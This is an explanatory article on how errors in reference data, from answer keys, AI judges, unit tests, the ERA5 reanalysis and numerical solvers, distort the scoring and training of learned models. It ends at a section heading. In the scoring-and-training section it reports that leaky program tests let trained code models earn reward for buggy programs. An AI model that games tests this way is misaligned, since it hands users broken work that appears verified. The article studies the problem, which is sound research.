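# Grading learned models against approximate references

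## What an approximate reference does to a score

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. To evaluate it, developers compare its outputs with a reference, such as human labels, an answer key, a numerical simulation, a suite of software tests, or another AI system's judgments. They often train the model against the same reference. All of these references contain errors, which make scores less precise, limit the score that a flawless model can reach, and under some conditions cause the worse of two models to score higher.

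Handwritten chess records provide an example small enough to check every disagreement. *Zugwise* (Trippen, 2026) describes a system that reads tournament players' handwritten score sheets and rebuilds the game, with a human operator settling the doubtful moves. Trippen ran it on all 45 games of one tournament section, while an experienced transcriber independently typed up the same sheets. The two records agreed on every move in 34 games. In the other 11 they differed at 13 points, and when Trippen checked each one against the handwriting, the transcriber was right on seven and the system on six. In one game the system read White's tenth move as Qe2 (queen to e2) and the transcriber typed Qd2, which would have left the queen open to capture for several moves. Using the transcriber's record as the answer key would have marked the system's correct reading wrong, and tuning the system to remove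 that "error" would have made it worse.

In another game the expert left one full move, a turn by each player, out of the record. The shortened game was still legal, so the omission wasn't obvious, but it shifted every later move out of alignment. A naive comparison would have counted the system's correct continuation as a long run of mistakes. The study is weakened by the fact that Trippen both operated the system and judged the disagreements. Also, nobody checked the moves on which the two records agreed.

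The *reference* is what someone compares a model's output with to score or train the model. Here, it is the expert's record. The *truth* is what the reference stands for, in this case the moves the players made. *Reference error* is the difference between the two. *Random error* is reference error that does not depend on the input or the model's output once the truth is fixed, like a slip of the typist's finger. *Systematic error* follows a pattern in the input or the output, so a model can learn it. The expert's record also has some systematic error. In four games it stops early, omitting 23 single moves, on sheets where time pressure had reduced the writing towards scribble. Trippen considers stopping there defensible, but the error is still systematic because the omissions occur where the handwriting is poor.

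A *shared error* is one that both the model and the reference make, so it doesn't lower the score. When a grader only accepts or rejects outputs, a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects, as Qe2 would have been, and a *false positive* is a wrong output that it accepts. Late in another game, the expert typed Kd4 when the king had gone to d5, and a reading system with the same misreading would have been marked correct.

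### When the output is a number

Suppose a model predicts a temperature. Write *e* for the model's error and *r* for the reference's error, both measured from the truth. The truth itself drops out when the two are compared, and only the difference *e* − *r* is left. Squaring it and averaging over the test cases (the average is written E[ ]) gives

measured mean squared error = E[(*e* − *r*)²] = E[*e*²] + E[*r*²] − 2E[*er*]

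The developer wants to know E[*e*²]. E[*r*²] is the reference's error, and E[*er*] is large when the model and the reference err in the same direction on the same cases.

If the reference error is random and averages zero, E[*er*] is also zero. Every model's measured mean squared error then rises by the same amount, E[*r*²], so the ranking stays the same, but the differences look smaller than they are. Suppose two models have true errors of size 0.5 and 1.0 (size meaning the square root of the mean square), and the reference has a random error of size 1.0. The measured errors are 1.12 and 1.41, so the first model's error looks about a fifth smaller than the second's when it is actually half as large.

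A model that shares some of the reference's error can score better than a perfect model. Suppose the model's error and the reference's error each have a mean of zero and a root mean square of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The measured mean squared error is then 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, and its square root is 0.63. A perfect model has *e* = 0, so its measured error is the reference's error, 1.0. At that correlation, any imperfect model whose true error is less than 1.6 times the reference's error scores better than a perfect one.

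A medical example nearly isolates the shared term. *False Confidence* (2026) examined software that outlines the neck bones in medical images, and scored one model's outlines of 76 images against two references. The overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.897 against outlines by experts and 0.973 against outlines by another model that had learned from the same experts' labels. Changing the reference therefore removed about three quarters of the measured error, although the predictions were identical. Overlap is not a squared error, so the formula does not apply exactly, but the mechanism is the same. The change also affected a fairness result. The gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, but the scatter within groups also fell, to about a quarter of its former size, and a difference that had not been statistically significant became significant.

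The added term E[*r*²] cancels out of a comparison only if both models are scored against the same reference. Weather centres, for example, often verify forecasts against their own reconstructions of the atmosphere. According to *HealDA* (2026), using different reconstructions can shift apparent skill by a day, in favour of the forecast with the blurrier reference. Differences between leading centres are typically much smaller than that, and a real gain of one day corresponds to about a decade of traditional model development.

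*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) points out that even a program that predicted every essay's true mark could not agree fully with human raters' marks, because the raters make errors. It adds that the agreement between two human raters can understate the ceiling on a program's agreement with a rater. If each rater has an independent error of size 1, the formula gives a difference of 1.41 between two raters, but only 1.0 between a perfect program and either rater. A program that agrees with a rater better than a second rater does may therefore still have room to improve.

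### When the reference is an answer key

For questions with a right answer, let *w* be the share of items on which the key is wrong. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the items where the key is right. On the others the model earns a mark only by giving the key's wrong answer, and *m* is the rate at which it does so. Adding up the two groups gives

score = (1 − *w*)*a* + *wm*

With one key in ten wrong, a model with *a* = 0.95 that never matches a wrong key scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A weaker model with *a* = 0.90 that matches six in ten of the wrong keys scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87. One point of *a* adds as much to the score here as nine points of *m*, so the better model's 5-point lead in real accuracy offsets only 45 points of the weaker model's 60-point lead in matching wrong keys.

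Chance alone would not explain an *m* of 0.6. If the key's errors fall at random on a four-option test, a model matches a wrong key only when it also makes a mistake and picks the same one of the three wrong options. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that happens on about 3% of the wrong keys. A much higher rate means that the errors are systematic or that the model was previously exposed to the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) names both possibilities, and notes that the model may share the rule of thumb that produced the bad labels.

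A perfect model matches no wrong keys, so its score is 1 − *w*. Any score above that line is evidence of a problem. Document classification has a striking case. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents into 16 types. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had annotators inspect every page over roughly two years, and they found about 10.5% of the labels in error. A perfect classifier would then score around 89.5%. The best published score is 98.8%. Even if that classifier made no mistake on the good labels, the formula requires it to have matched about 89% of the bad ones. (On 1.5% of pages the given label is one of two defensible ones, and matching it is no fault. Counting those labels as good lowers the figure only to 87%.)

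A classifier can learn to repeat wrong labels because the errors follow a pattern. Of the pages labelled as letters that Larson and Leach moved to another category, 83.9% were memos, so a model can learn to call this kind of memo a letter. It can also use the identification codes printed on most pages, which show where in the archive a page came from. That location correlates with the label, whether or not the label fits the page. On the 1,166 test pages with a corrected label, LayoutLMv3, a neural network that uses a page's text, layout and image, repeated the old wrong label 75.8% of the time. A simple linear classifier using word frequencies did so 56.8% of the time.

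Correcting the test set reversed the ranking of two models. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8%, and a linear classifier that combined word frequencies with ready-made image features scored 93.1%. Larson and Leach then corrected the test labels they could, removed the pages whose labels they could not correct, and rescored the same predictions. The linear classifier now scored 94.8% and LayoutLMv3 94.6%. A 0.2-point lead means little, but losing a 1.7-point lead matters in a field where, as they note, successive versions of a model differ by less than one point.

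A single wrong reference value can make correct answers to a problem score lower than incorrect ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, built a test from contest problems and took their reference values from award-winning human papers. One problem concerns a dragon dance, in which a long chain of people winds along a path and nobody's handle may move faster than 2 m/s. The human paper gave the head's top speed as 1.406 m/s, but its calculation had checked only whole seconds and missed the moment when one handle would reach 2.257 m/s. Twelve AI models found the correct value, 1.246 m/s, and scored 49.82% on the problem, while two gave the paper's impossible value and scored 100%. Wu and colleagues discovered the error because they also checked answers against the problem's physical constraints, independently of the reference.

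*w* can also vary within a test. Builders of hard benchmarks often keep only the items that current models fail, and a correct answer is marked as a failure when the key is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much this concentrates errors in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. According to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but the share rises to 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. A perfect classifier would score at most 39% on a benchmark made of those images. Error rates vary among the published benchmarks that Guo audited. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label, while ImageNet-A, a similar set, shows no more errors than ImageNet itself.

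Still, a large *w* does not necessarily change a leaderboard much. When Guo rescored models on those ImageNet-Hard pictures against the relabelled answers, the best model's accuracy changed by one point and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. If all models match wrong keys at the same rate *m*, the term *wm* is the same for all of them and they rank in order of *a*, so only differences in *m* can change that order.

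We therefore need to know *m*, which cannot be worked out from the score alone. A model that scores 0.87 on a key with a tenth of its answers wrong could have an *a* anywhere from 0.86, if it matches every wrong answer in the key, to 0.97, if it matches none. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) computes similar bounds for medical diagnosis models tested against AI-made labels. The best case assumes that the model and the labels agree as often as possible, and the worst case assumes that they agree as rarely as possible.

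### When the grader accepts or rejects

Unit tests and AI judges often hold no list of answers to match. They look at an output and pass it or fail it. Let the false positive rate be the share of wrong outputs that the grader passes, and the false negative rate the share of correct outputs that it fails. A model with true accuracy θ earns marks for the correct outputs that get through and for the wrong ones that slip through:

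score = θ × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

score = false positive rate + *J* × θ, where *J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

*J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of a true difference that remains after grading. Fiedler (2026) uses it for AI judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and traces it to papers by Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. A perfect grader has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero the grader is more likely to pass a wrong output than a right one.

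With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, *J* is 0.7. Models with true accuracies of 60% and 70% then score 52% and 59%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. A perfect model scores 80%, and a model that is always wrong scores 10%. The better model still scores higher, but the narrower gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Because the chance variation in a score stays about as large as before, separating the two models takes roughly twice as many test items (1/0.7² is about 2). A developer who knows both error rates can also calculate the true accuracy, θ, from the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with rates estimated from a small human-labelled sample.

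All of this assumes that the two rates are the same for every model under comparison. They are if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output is correct. The rates differ when the mistakes also depend on something else about the output, such as its style or the kind of bug it contains, and the models differ in that respect. For example, a test suite that doesn't include an empty list passes every program that fails only on empty lists, so a model that often writes that bug has a higher false positive rate than the others.

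Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the damage. For each model, or each experimental condition, define the net bias

*b* = false positive rate × (1 − θ) − false negative rate × θ

Let *b* be the share of a model's outputs that the grader wrongly marks correct minus the share that it wrongly marks incorrect. The measured gap between two models equals the true gap plus the difference between their values of *b*. If the weaker model's *b* exceeds the stronger model's by more than the true gap, the weaker model scores higher.

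Fiedler found such a flip on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a larger one, Mistral Large, judged their reasoning without seeing the final answers. By the answer key, Gemma was right on 76.6% of the questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of about 5 points for Gemma. The judge's scores were 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen, which put Gemma nearly 13 points behind.

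| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (by the key) | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Net bias *b*, in points | −6.7 | +10.8 |
| False positive rate | 65% | 61% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 1% |
| *J* | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The judge often accepted wrong answers from both models, but it treated their correct answers differently, rejecting a quarter of Gemma's and almost none of Qwen's. With these rates, the formula predicts scores of 72% for Gemma and 88% for Qwen. This reproduces the reversal but not the exact figures, because Fiedler estimated the rates on one third of the questions and the scores on the rest.

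Good overall accuracy in the grader does not prevent this. Crayton studied how six language models respond to questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under prompts that apply different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.916 over a balanced sample of 288 responses, which most researchers would accept. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, that spread could partly be chance, and a formal test did not rule that out. A separate check on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. Based on the scorer's labels, expressing certainty in the prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. Based on the labels of a second AI rater, which served as the reference,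 the rise was 2.3 points and not distinguishable from zero. No human labelled these responses, so the 2.3-point estimate also contains reference error.

Equal error rates do not make *b* equal either, because the same rates produce a different net bias at a different θ. This is why the true gap of 10 points above became 7. When *J* is above zero, equal rates can shrink a gap but cannot widen or reverse it.

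### Scoring and training

People use a reference to score a model or to train it, and the reference's errors do different harm in each case. Errors in scoring leave the model unchanged but can mislead people about it. A buyer might pick the wrong product, or researchers might report progress that did not happen. If the reference is used for training, the model itself can learn to be wrong.

Random error does much less harm in training than systematic error. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average reference value for each kind of input. Given enough data, random errors with an average of zero cancel out, but the model learns the systematic errors. Suppose a reference's error has a systematic part of size 0.8 and an unrelated random part of size 0.6, which combine to size 1. A model that learns this reference as well as possible has a true error of 0.8. Its measured error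 against the same reference is 0.6, because the two differ only by the random part. A perfect model's measured error is 1.0. Using the same reference for training and scoring therefore gives the model errors that the score doesn't detect. For accept-or-reject rewards, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) both derive that *J* scales what the model can learn from the grader.

An approximate reference can make a score wrong without making the trained model noticeably worse on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a set of program tests that let some bugs through with training on a hardened set. The leaky tests inflated the reward recorded during training by 8.37 points, and close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. On held-out problems, however, the difference between the two trained models stayed within a margin the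 study had fixed in advance.

The document study showed the reverse. Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels, and its score on RVL-CDIP's test pages rose only from 94.8% on the original test labels to 97.5% on the corrected ones. On 1,002 pages from other sources, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from handwritten pages. Networks trained on the original labels recognised 16% to 31% of these, while those trained on the corrected labels recognised 93%.

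## Weather models graded against reanalysis

Weather stations, balloons and satellites sample the atmosphere unevenly, so there is no complete record of past weather for a model to learn from. Researchers instead use a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather on a regular grid by combining observations with a physics model's forecasts. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid with about 31 km spacing.

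ERA5 combines forecasts with observations by *data assimilation*, in windows of 12 hours. For each window, a short forecast from the previous window's result provides a first guess, the *background*. The assimilation then moves the background towards the observations made during the window, by an amount that depends on the errors assumed in the background and in the observations. The result is the *analysis*. The number of observations grew from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to 24 million in 2019, but some regions still have few, and there the analysis stays close to the background and keeps the background's errors. The background comes from a version of the physics model that ECMWF put into operation in March 2016 and has since replaced.

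Most AI weather models are trained to predict ERA5's field for a given hour from the state of the atmosphere some hours earlier. Developers then usually score them on ERA5 fields from later years. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) set up the standard benchmark on this basis and found that the scores partly reflect how ERA5 is made. A forecast that starts at 00:00 falls near the beginning of an assimilation window, which runs from 21:00 to 09:00. To predict 06:00, an AI model only has to imitate the physics model that ERA5 uses within the window. By 12:00 a new window has begun, so the AI model has the harder task of also predicting how new observations will shift the analysis. As a result, the AI models' errors relative to a physics model zigzag every six hours, a pattern that comes from ERA5's windows and not from the weather.

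### The Ethiopian error

Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study GraphCast's errors and found an error in ERA5, which they report in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*. GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. It was trained on ERA5 for 1979–2017 to minimise squared error, with an especially large weight on the temperature two metres above the ground. Christensen and colleagues started it from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016 and compared each six-hour forecast with ERA5's field for the same time.

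On some mornings the forecasts were up to 5 K (5 °C) colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km across, centred on Addis Ababa. The researchers counted an event whenever the average over a six-by-six-degree box was more than 1.5 K colder than ERA5. At 06:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Ethiopia, events occurred on 7.2% of dates. At the other three times of day they occurred on at most 1.5%.

When Christensen and colleagues plotted the temperatures over time, they found abrupt jumps in ERA5 but not in GraphCast's forecasts, although GraphCast had seemed the obvious source of the discrepancy. ECMWF's *operational analysis*, which the centre produces every day to start its live forecasts, had similar jumps, while the physics model's background forecasts did not. Two very different models therefore agreed with each other and disagreed with both analyses.

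Both models could still have missed a real, short-lived kind of weather that the observations had caught. Such weather should leave other traces, so the researchers compared cloud, rain, evaporation, radiation and humidity on days with and without events. They found no significant differences. The temperatures of the ground surface and of the air higher up did not jump either. The researchers concluded that the two-metre temperature in ERA5 was wrong, and the ECMWF members of the team then found the cause.

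ERA5 produces its two-metre temperature in a separate, simpler step than the rest of the analysis. Every six hours, this step compares station reports with the background forecast for that hour, and spreads the differences over the surrounding grid. Over Ethiopia it goes wrong as follows:

1. A cluster of stations often sends no report at 06:00 UTC and reports at 09:00 UTC instead, which is local noon.
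2. When a station has no report for the hour, the procedure takes the nearest one within three hours on either side. Often there is also a report from 03:00, but the procedure prefers the later of the two. It therefore compares a noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m., and the forecast looks much too cold.
3. A quality check rejects any report that differs from the background by more than 7.5 °C. This usually removes the noon reports. On days when the temperature rises less than usual, the difference can fall below the limit, and the report gets through.
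4. The procedure corrects each grid point using the 50 nearest stations, with an influence that fades over several hundred kilometres. Only 20 to 30 reports typically cover a region of about 700 km by 700 km, so a few misdated ones warm all of it.

The limit of 7.5 °C is loose because the temperature at a mountain station can differ a lot from the average over its grid cell, and a tighter limit would throw away good reports.

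The size of the jumps follows from the weights, which the procedure calculates by assuming a typical error of 1.5 K in the background and 2 K in a report. One report exactly at a grid point gets a weight of 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so a false difference of 7 K would warm the analysis by 2.5 K. Three such reports at the same point would warm it by 4.4 K if the procedure treats their errors as independent. These errors are not independent, because they all come from the same three-hour gap.

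Christensen and colleagues also found the error in the earlier years they sampled, with events at 06:00 on 8.0% of dates in 1980, 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2010. ERA5's own uncertainty estimate, which comes from the spread among ten coarser reanalyses, does little to flag the error. In the tenth of cases where GraphCast and ERA5 differed most, the typical difference was 3.0 K, but the spread was only 0.51 K, compared with about 0.45 K in the other cases.

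Scoring against ERA5 penalises a model for correctly forecasting morning warming events that ERA5 misses. If these events typically raise the region's average temperature by 3 K and occur on 7.2% of dates, a perfect 06:00 forecast of that average would have a measured root mean square error of 0.8 K.

### How much of the error GraphCast learned

GraphCast did not reproduce the jumps, or the comparison would never have revealed them. Christensen and colleagues looked for subtler effects in two ways.

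With the event days removed, GraphCast's forecasts at 06:00 were on average 0.14 K too warm over the Ethiopian box. This bias is at the 98.8th percentile among about 186,000 randomly placed land boxes of the same size, which is consistent with GraphCast having shifted its forecasts towards the faulty values. However, a cold bias of 0.14 K would have been unremarkable, at about the 9th percentile, so biases of this size are common elsewhere.

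The warm bias is close to what squared-error training should produce. If the input doesn't show when a misdated report will get through, the best strategy is to add the average error to every morning's forecast. Events occurred on an average of 4.4% of dates across the five sampled periods. At 3 K each, they average 0.13 K over all dates. The close match is partly luck, because the frequency varied a lot between years and 3 K is the typical size only for 2014–16. Still, it suggests that GraphCast learned roughly as much of the error as it could predict.

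In the second test, forecasts started at 06:00 and were checked at 12:00. Those that started from a faulty field were 0.15 K too cold on average, and the others were 0.045 K too cold. A false warming of about 3 K therefore made the next forecast only about 0.1 K colder.

Christensen and colleagues suggest that GraphCast may be able to detect that the surface temperature does not fit the temperatures in the air above. Its input contains the information needed for this, as it includes 37 levels of the atmosphere and also the state six hours earlier. They see a further hint in the timing of the events, which are not purely random but occur more often on days with a small daily temperature range.

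But GraphCast could learn this from ERA5 itself, without any general grasp of physics. At 12:00, ERA5 has the error on only 0.2% of dates. During training, nearly every morning with the error was therefore paired with a target six hours later that didn't have it, so carrying the false warmth forward would have increased GraphCast's training error.

The evidence has other limits. The two groups of forecasts cover different days, and the events tend to fall on days with a small temperature range, so some of the 0.1 K may be due to the weather. All the forecasts fall within GraphCast's training period, so they do not show how it handles such a fault in new data. The study did not retrain the model on a corrected ERA5 and compare the results, which would be the cleanest test. It also covers only one model and one error, and this error was easy to avoid learning because it was intermittent and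 hard to predict.

GraphCast could have learned in full an error that occurred every morning. Its forecasts would then have matched ERA5, and the comparison would not have revealed the error. Christensen and colleagues recommend searching a reanalysis for errors by looking for sudden, local differences from a trained model's short forecasts. The main limitation of this method is that it can find only the errors that the model failed to learn.

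Within that limit, the method is useful. Weather centres can already compare their analyses with their own background forecasts. Outsiders often cannot get those forecasts, but they can use GraphCast to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The maps for 1980 and 1990 also show many differences outside Ethiopia that the study does not explain. Each would need the same kind of checks before anyone could attribute it to ERA5.

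The study also proposes fixes. The procedure could compare each report with a forecast for the same hour and use the 03:00 and 09:00 reports together so that their errors partly cancel. A more thorough solution would be to analyse two-metre temperature in the main assimilation, which ECMWF is working towards. Until then, developers could give less weight in training to values with high estimated uncertainty in ERA5, though this would help little in Ethiopia, where the spread changes little on event days.

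### Whose analysis should count?

The Ethiopian error affects one region at one time of day. Replacing ERA5 with a different reference affects every score, and researchers disagree about which reference is fair.

The main physics-based competitor is HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. HRES starts from the operational analysis, which differs from ERA5, so it would have an error at hour zero if scored against ERA5, while an AI model that starts from ERA5 would have none. Rasp and colleagues therefore score HRES against the operational analysis and the AI models against ERA5, and many later studies do the same. The handicap from scoring HRES against ERA5 is largest in the first days of a forecast, but for two-metre temperature it lasts much longer.

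One objection is that the systems are now graded against different references, so the references' errors no longer cancel, and each system can share errors with its own analysis. Starting from ERA5 also gives a model an advantage, because ERA5 at 00:00 already includes observations from up to nine hours later, while the operational analysis includes them only up to three hours later. Rasp and colleagues report that GraphCast's error varies by up to 5% depending on whether its starting hour has the longer or the shorter look-ahead.

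Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, add that scoring against the training data is enough to favour AI models, because training fits them to one particular estimate of the atmosphere and nobody tunes a physics model that way. Their solution is to start every model from the operational analysis and score them all against it, using versions of the AI models adapted to operational data. WeatherBench 2 offers another like-for-like comparison, with forecasts ECMWF made by running ERA5's own physics model from ERA5.

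Grading all the models against ECMWF's operational analysis removes the objection that they had different references, but the analysis still isn't neutral. It is built partly from background forecasts by ECMWF's physics model, so HRES can share errors with it. The adapted AI models were also trained on this analysis.

### Records that exist in only one analysis

The choice of reference matters most for extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted record heat over land in 2022, meaning temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour. ERA5 contained 622,799 such cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The operational analysis therefore misses 49% of the records in ERA5, and ERA5 misses 60% of those in the operational analysis. Few non-record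 cases are false positives, so *J* is about 0.5 if ERA5 is treated as the truth and 0.4 if the operational analysis is. Many of the mismatched records were close to each other in time and place, so these figures overstate the difference between the two analyses.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. They scored each system's probability forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). When scored against the operational analysis, WeatherNext 2 improved on the ensemble's score for records by 24% and WeatherGen by 21% at three days ahead. When scored against ERA5, the ensemble beat both AI models at three days, but both beat it at three and a half days.

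Most of the AI models' losses under ERA5 came from records that exist only in the operational analysis. The models had given these records higher probabilities than the ensemble had, which improved their scores against the operational analysis but counted as false alarms against ERA5. Much of their advantage also disappeared over mountains, where the 9 km operational analysis resolves detail that ERA5 smooths out, because both models had learned that detail from operational data.

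An older Google model, GenCast, showed the reverse pattern on forecasts for 2020. The version trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 but did worst of all the models against the operational analysis. For each reference, the AI model that won was the one trained on that reference.

To break the tie, Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen again beat the ensemble, by 10% and 7% at three days and by 19% and 16% at three and a half days. This supports the ranking from the operational analysis, but the lead at three days is less than half as large as it was under that analysis. The station measurements are not fully independent either, because both analyses use them.

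The researchers also corrected the Brier scores for the disagreement between the analyses. They treated one analysis as the truth and the other as a grader whose error rates they estimated separately for different forecast probabilities. The two AI models scored better whichever analysis was treated as the truth. Because the correction divides by *J*, small mistakes in the error rates have a larger effect as *J* approaches zero, and the researchers treat the result as only indicative when *J* is below 0.05.

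Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that HRES beat several AI models on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast lengths, the opposite of what Wessel's team concluded. They scored each model against its own analysis, but the result held when they used the operational analysis for all of them. The measure of success explains more of the conflict than the reference does. Zhang's team mostly measured errors when a record did occur, which rewards a model for predicting extremes often and ignores its false alarms. Biegert and colleagues kept the reference fixed and found that HRES tended to win on that measure, while AI models generally won on measures that also count false alarms.

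How much the choice of reference matters probably also depends on the grid's resolution. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) got broadly similar results with ERA5 and with the operational analysis. Their 1.5-degree grid was six times coarser than the one Wessel and colleagues used, and averaging over such large cells removes much of the mountain detail on which the two analyses differ.

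### Weather stations as the reference

Scoring forecasts against station measurements avoids relying on the physics model used to produce an analysis. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) used wind speed measurements from 12 stations among fjords and coastal mountains to compare HRES with GraphCast and with FourCastNet 3, another neural network trained on ERA5. The forecasts were from 2016 to 2022 and extended up to three days ahead.

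| Root mean square error in wind speed (m/s) | Against stations | Against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.89 | 1.31 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | 1.14 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | 1.24 |
| ERA5 itself | 2.71 | – |

HRES has the largest error of the three models against ERA5 and the smallest against the stations, though its lead there is slight. When Chen and colleagues resampled the 12 stations, only the gap between HRES and FourCastNet 3 was distinguishable from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that GraphCast's 13% advantage over HRES disappears against the stations than that HRES is better. The ranking also changes for strong winds (10.8 m/s and above), where FourCastNet 3 had the smallest error and all three models predicted far too little wind.

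In the last row of the table, ERA5 differs from the stations by 2.71 m/s, more than twice as much as any of the models differs from ERA5. If the stations are taken as the truth, the squared-error formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.92 between GraphCast's errors and ERA5's, and about 0.89 between HRES's errors and ERA5's.

These correlations overstate how much the models inherited from ERA5. A station measures the wind at one point, while the models and ERA5 describe an average over a cell tens of kilometres wide. Where a ridge or fjord channels the wind past a station, the models and ERA5 all miss the effect. A regional reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid matched the stations more closely, with an error of 2.41 m/s, so part of the mismatch comes from resolution. Separating this mismatch from real forecast error requires a third source with independent errors.

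The same problem affects a larger comparison by Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) in *MAUSAM*, which tested seven AI models against 458 Indian weather stations and found errors 15–45% larger than against ERA5. They describe the usual practice of scoring models on the data they trained on as circular. But circularity cannot explain the whole increase, because each station measures a single point, and even a perfect forecast of a grid cell's average would show some error against it.

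Gupta and colleagues' comparison of several references gives clearer evidence that models reproduce the data they were trained on. Most of the models came closest to ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on sixteen datasets, came closest to HRES, as did GraphCast in forecasts beyond one day. The researchers attribute GraphCast's result to its additional training on HRES data.

Rainfall comparisons can support a conclusion even when the new reference is doubtful. Over the whole monsoon season, the AI models predicted slightly more rain than India's gauges recorded, but gauges lose rain to wind and splashing, so the models may not be too wet. The models also predicted less moderate and heavy rain than the gauges recorded, although they closely matched ERA5's distribution. Gauge losses cannot explain this shortfall, because correcting for them would make it larger.

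## Neural networks trained on numerical solutions of equations

ERA5 combines observations with a physics model, but many learned models get their training data from a physics model alone. *Partial differential equations* (PDEs) describe airflow, heat and waves by relating how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. Most of these equations can't be solved with a formula, so engineers use a *solver*, a program that computes an approximate solution. Solvers are often slow, so researchers train neural networks, called *emulators*, on their output to get similar results faster.

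A solver's error is easier for a network to learn than the dating errors in the Ethiopian reports, because it depends only on the state the solver starts from. It is also easier to study, because a few simple equations have exact solutions that researchers can compare with the output of both the solver and the network.

### Where a solver's errors come from

A solver stores the state as values on a grid and advances it in time steps. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) explains the usual methods and how much computation they require.

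The grid causes an error because the solver replaces each slope with a difference between neighbouring values, which drops the later terms of a Taylor series. The dropped terms are the *truncation error*. Stepping through time causes a similar error, and the two together make up the *discretisation error*. An *explicit* method calculates the new state directly from the old one, but usually becomes unstable if the step is too long. An *implicit* method includes the unknown new state in the calculation. It tolerates longer steps but tends to blur the solution more.

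Implicit methods also solve a system of equations at every step, often iteratively, by improving a guess until it changes very little. Stopping early saves time but leaves a further error.

These errors can be large. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) ran OpenFOAM, a widely used flow solver, on a standard car shape at three levels of cost. The predicted surface pressures differed from those of a long reference run by 11%, 16% and 24%. The reference run used the large mesh, so these figures exclude that mesh's own error.

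The *advection equation* shows most clearly what a discretisation error looks like. It describes a pattern that moves at a constant speed *c*, like smoke in a steady wind:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *c* ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

In the exact solution the pattern moves without changing shape. The simplest solver is the explicit *upwind* method, which takes the slope from the side the wind comes from. If the pattern should move half a cell per step, the method replaces each cell's value with the average of that value and its upwind neighbour's. A spike of height 1 in a single cell becomes two cells of 0.5, and then three cells of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After four steps it covers five cells. Its centre has correctly moved two cells, but its peak has fallen to 0.375.

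This blurring is called *numerical diffusion* because the leading truncation error has the same mathematical form as physical diffusion, although the equation itself contains none. For a pattern that moves at speed *c* through cells of width Δ*x*, crossing *C* cells per step, the diffusion coefficient is *c*Δ*x*(1 − *C*)/2 for the explicit upwind method and *c*Δ*x*(1 + *C*)/2 for the implicit one. The error is systematic because it blurs short waves much more than long ones.

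### Emulators that beat their own solver

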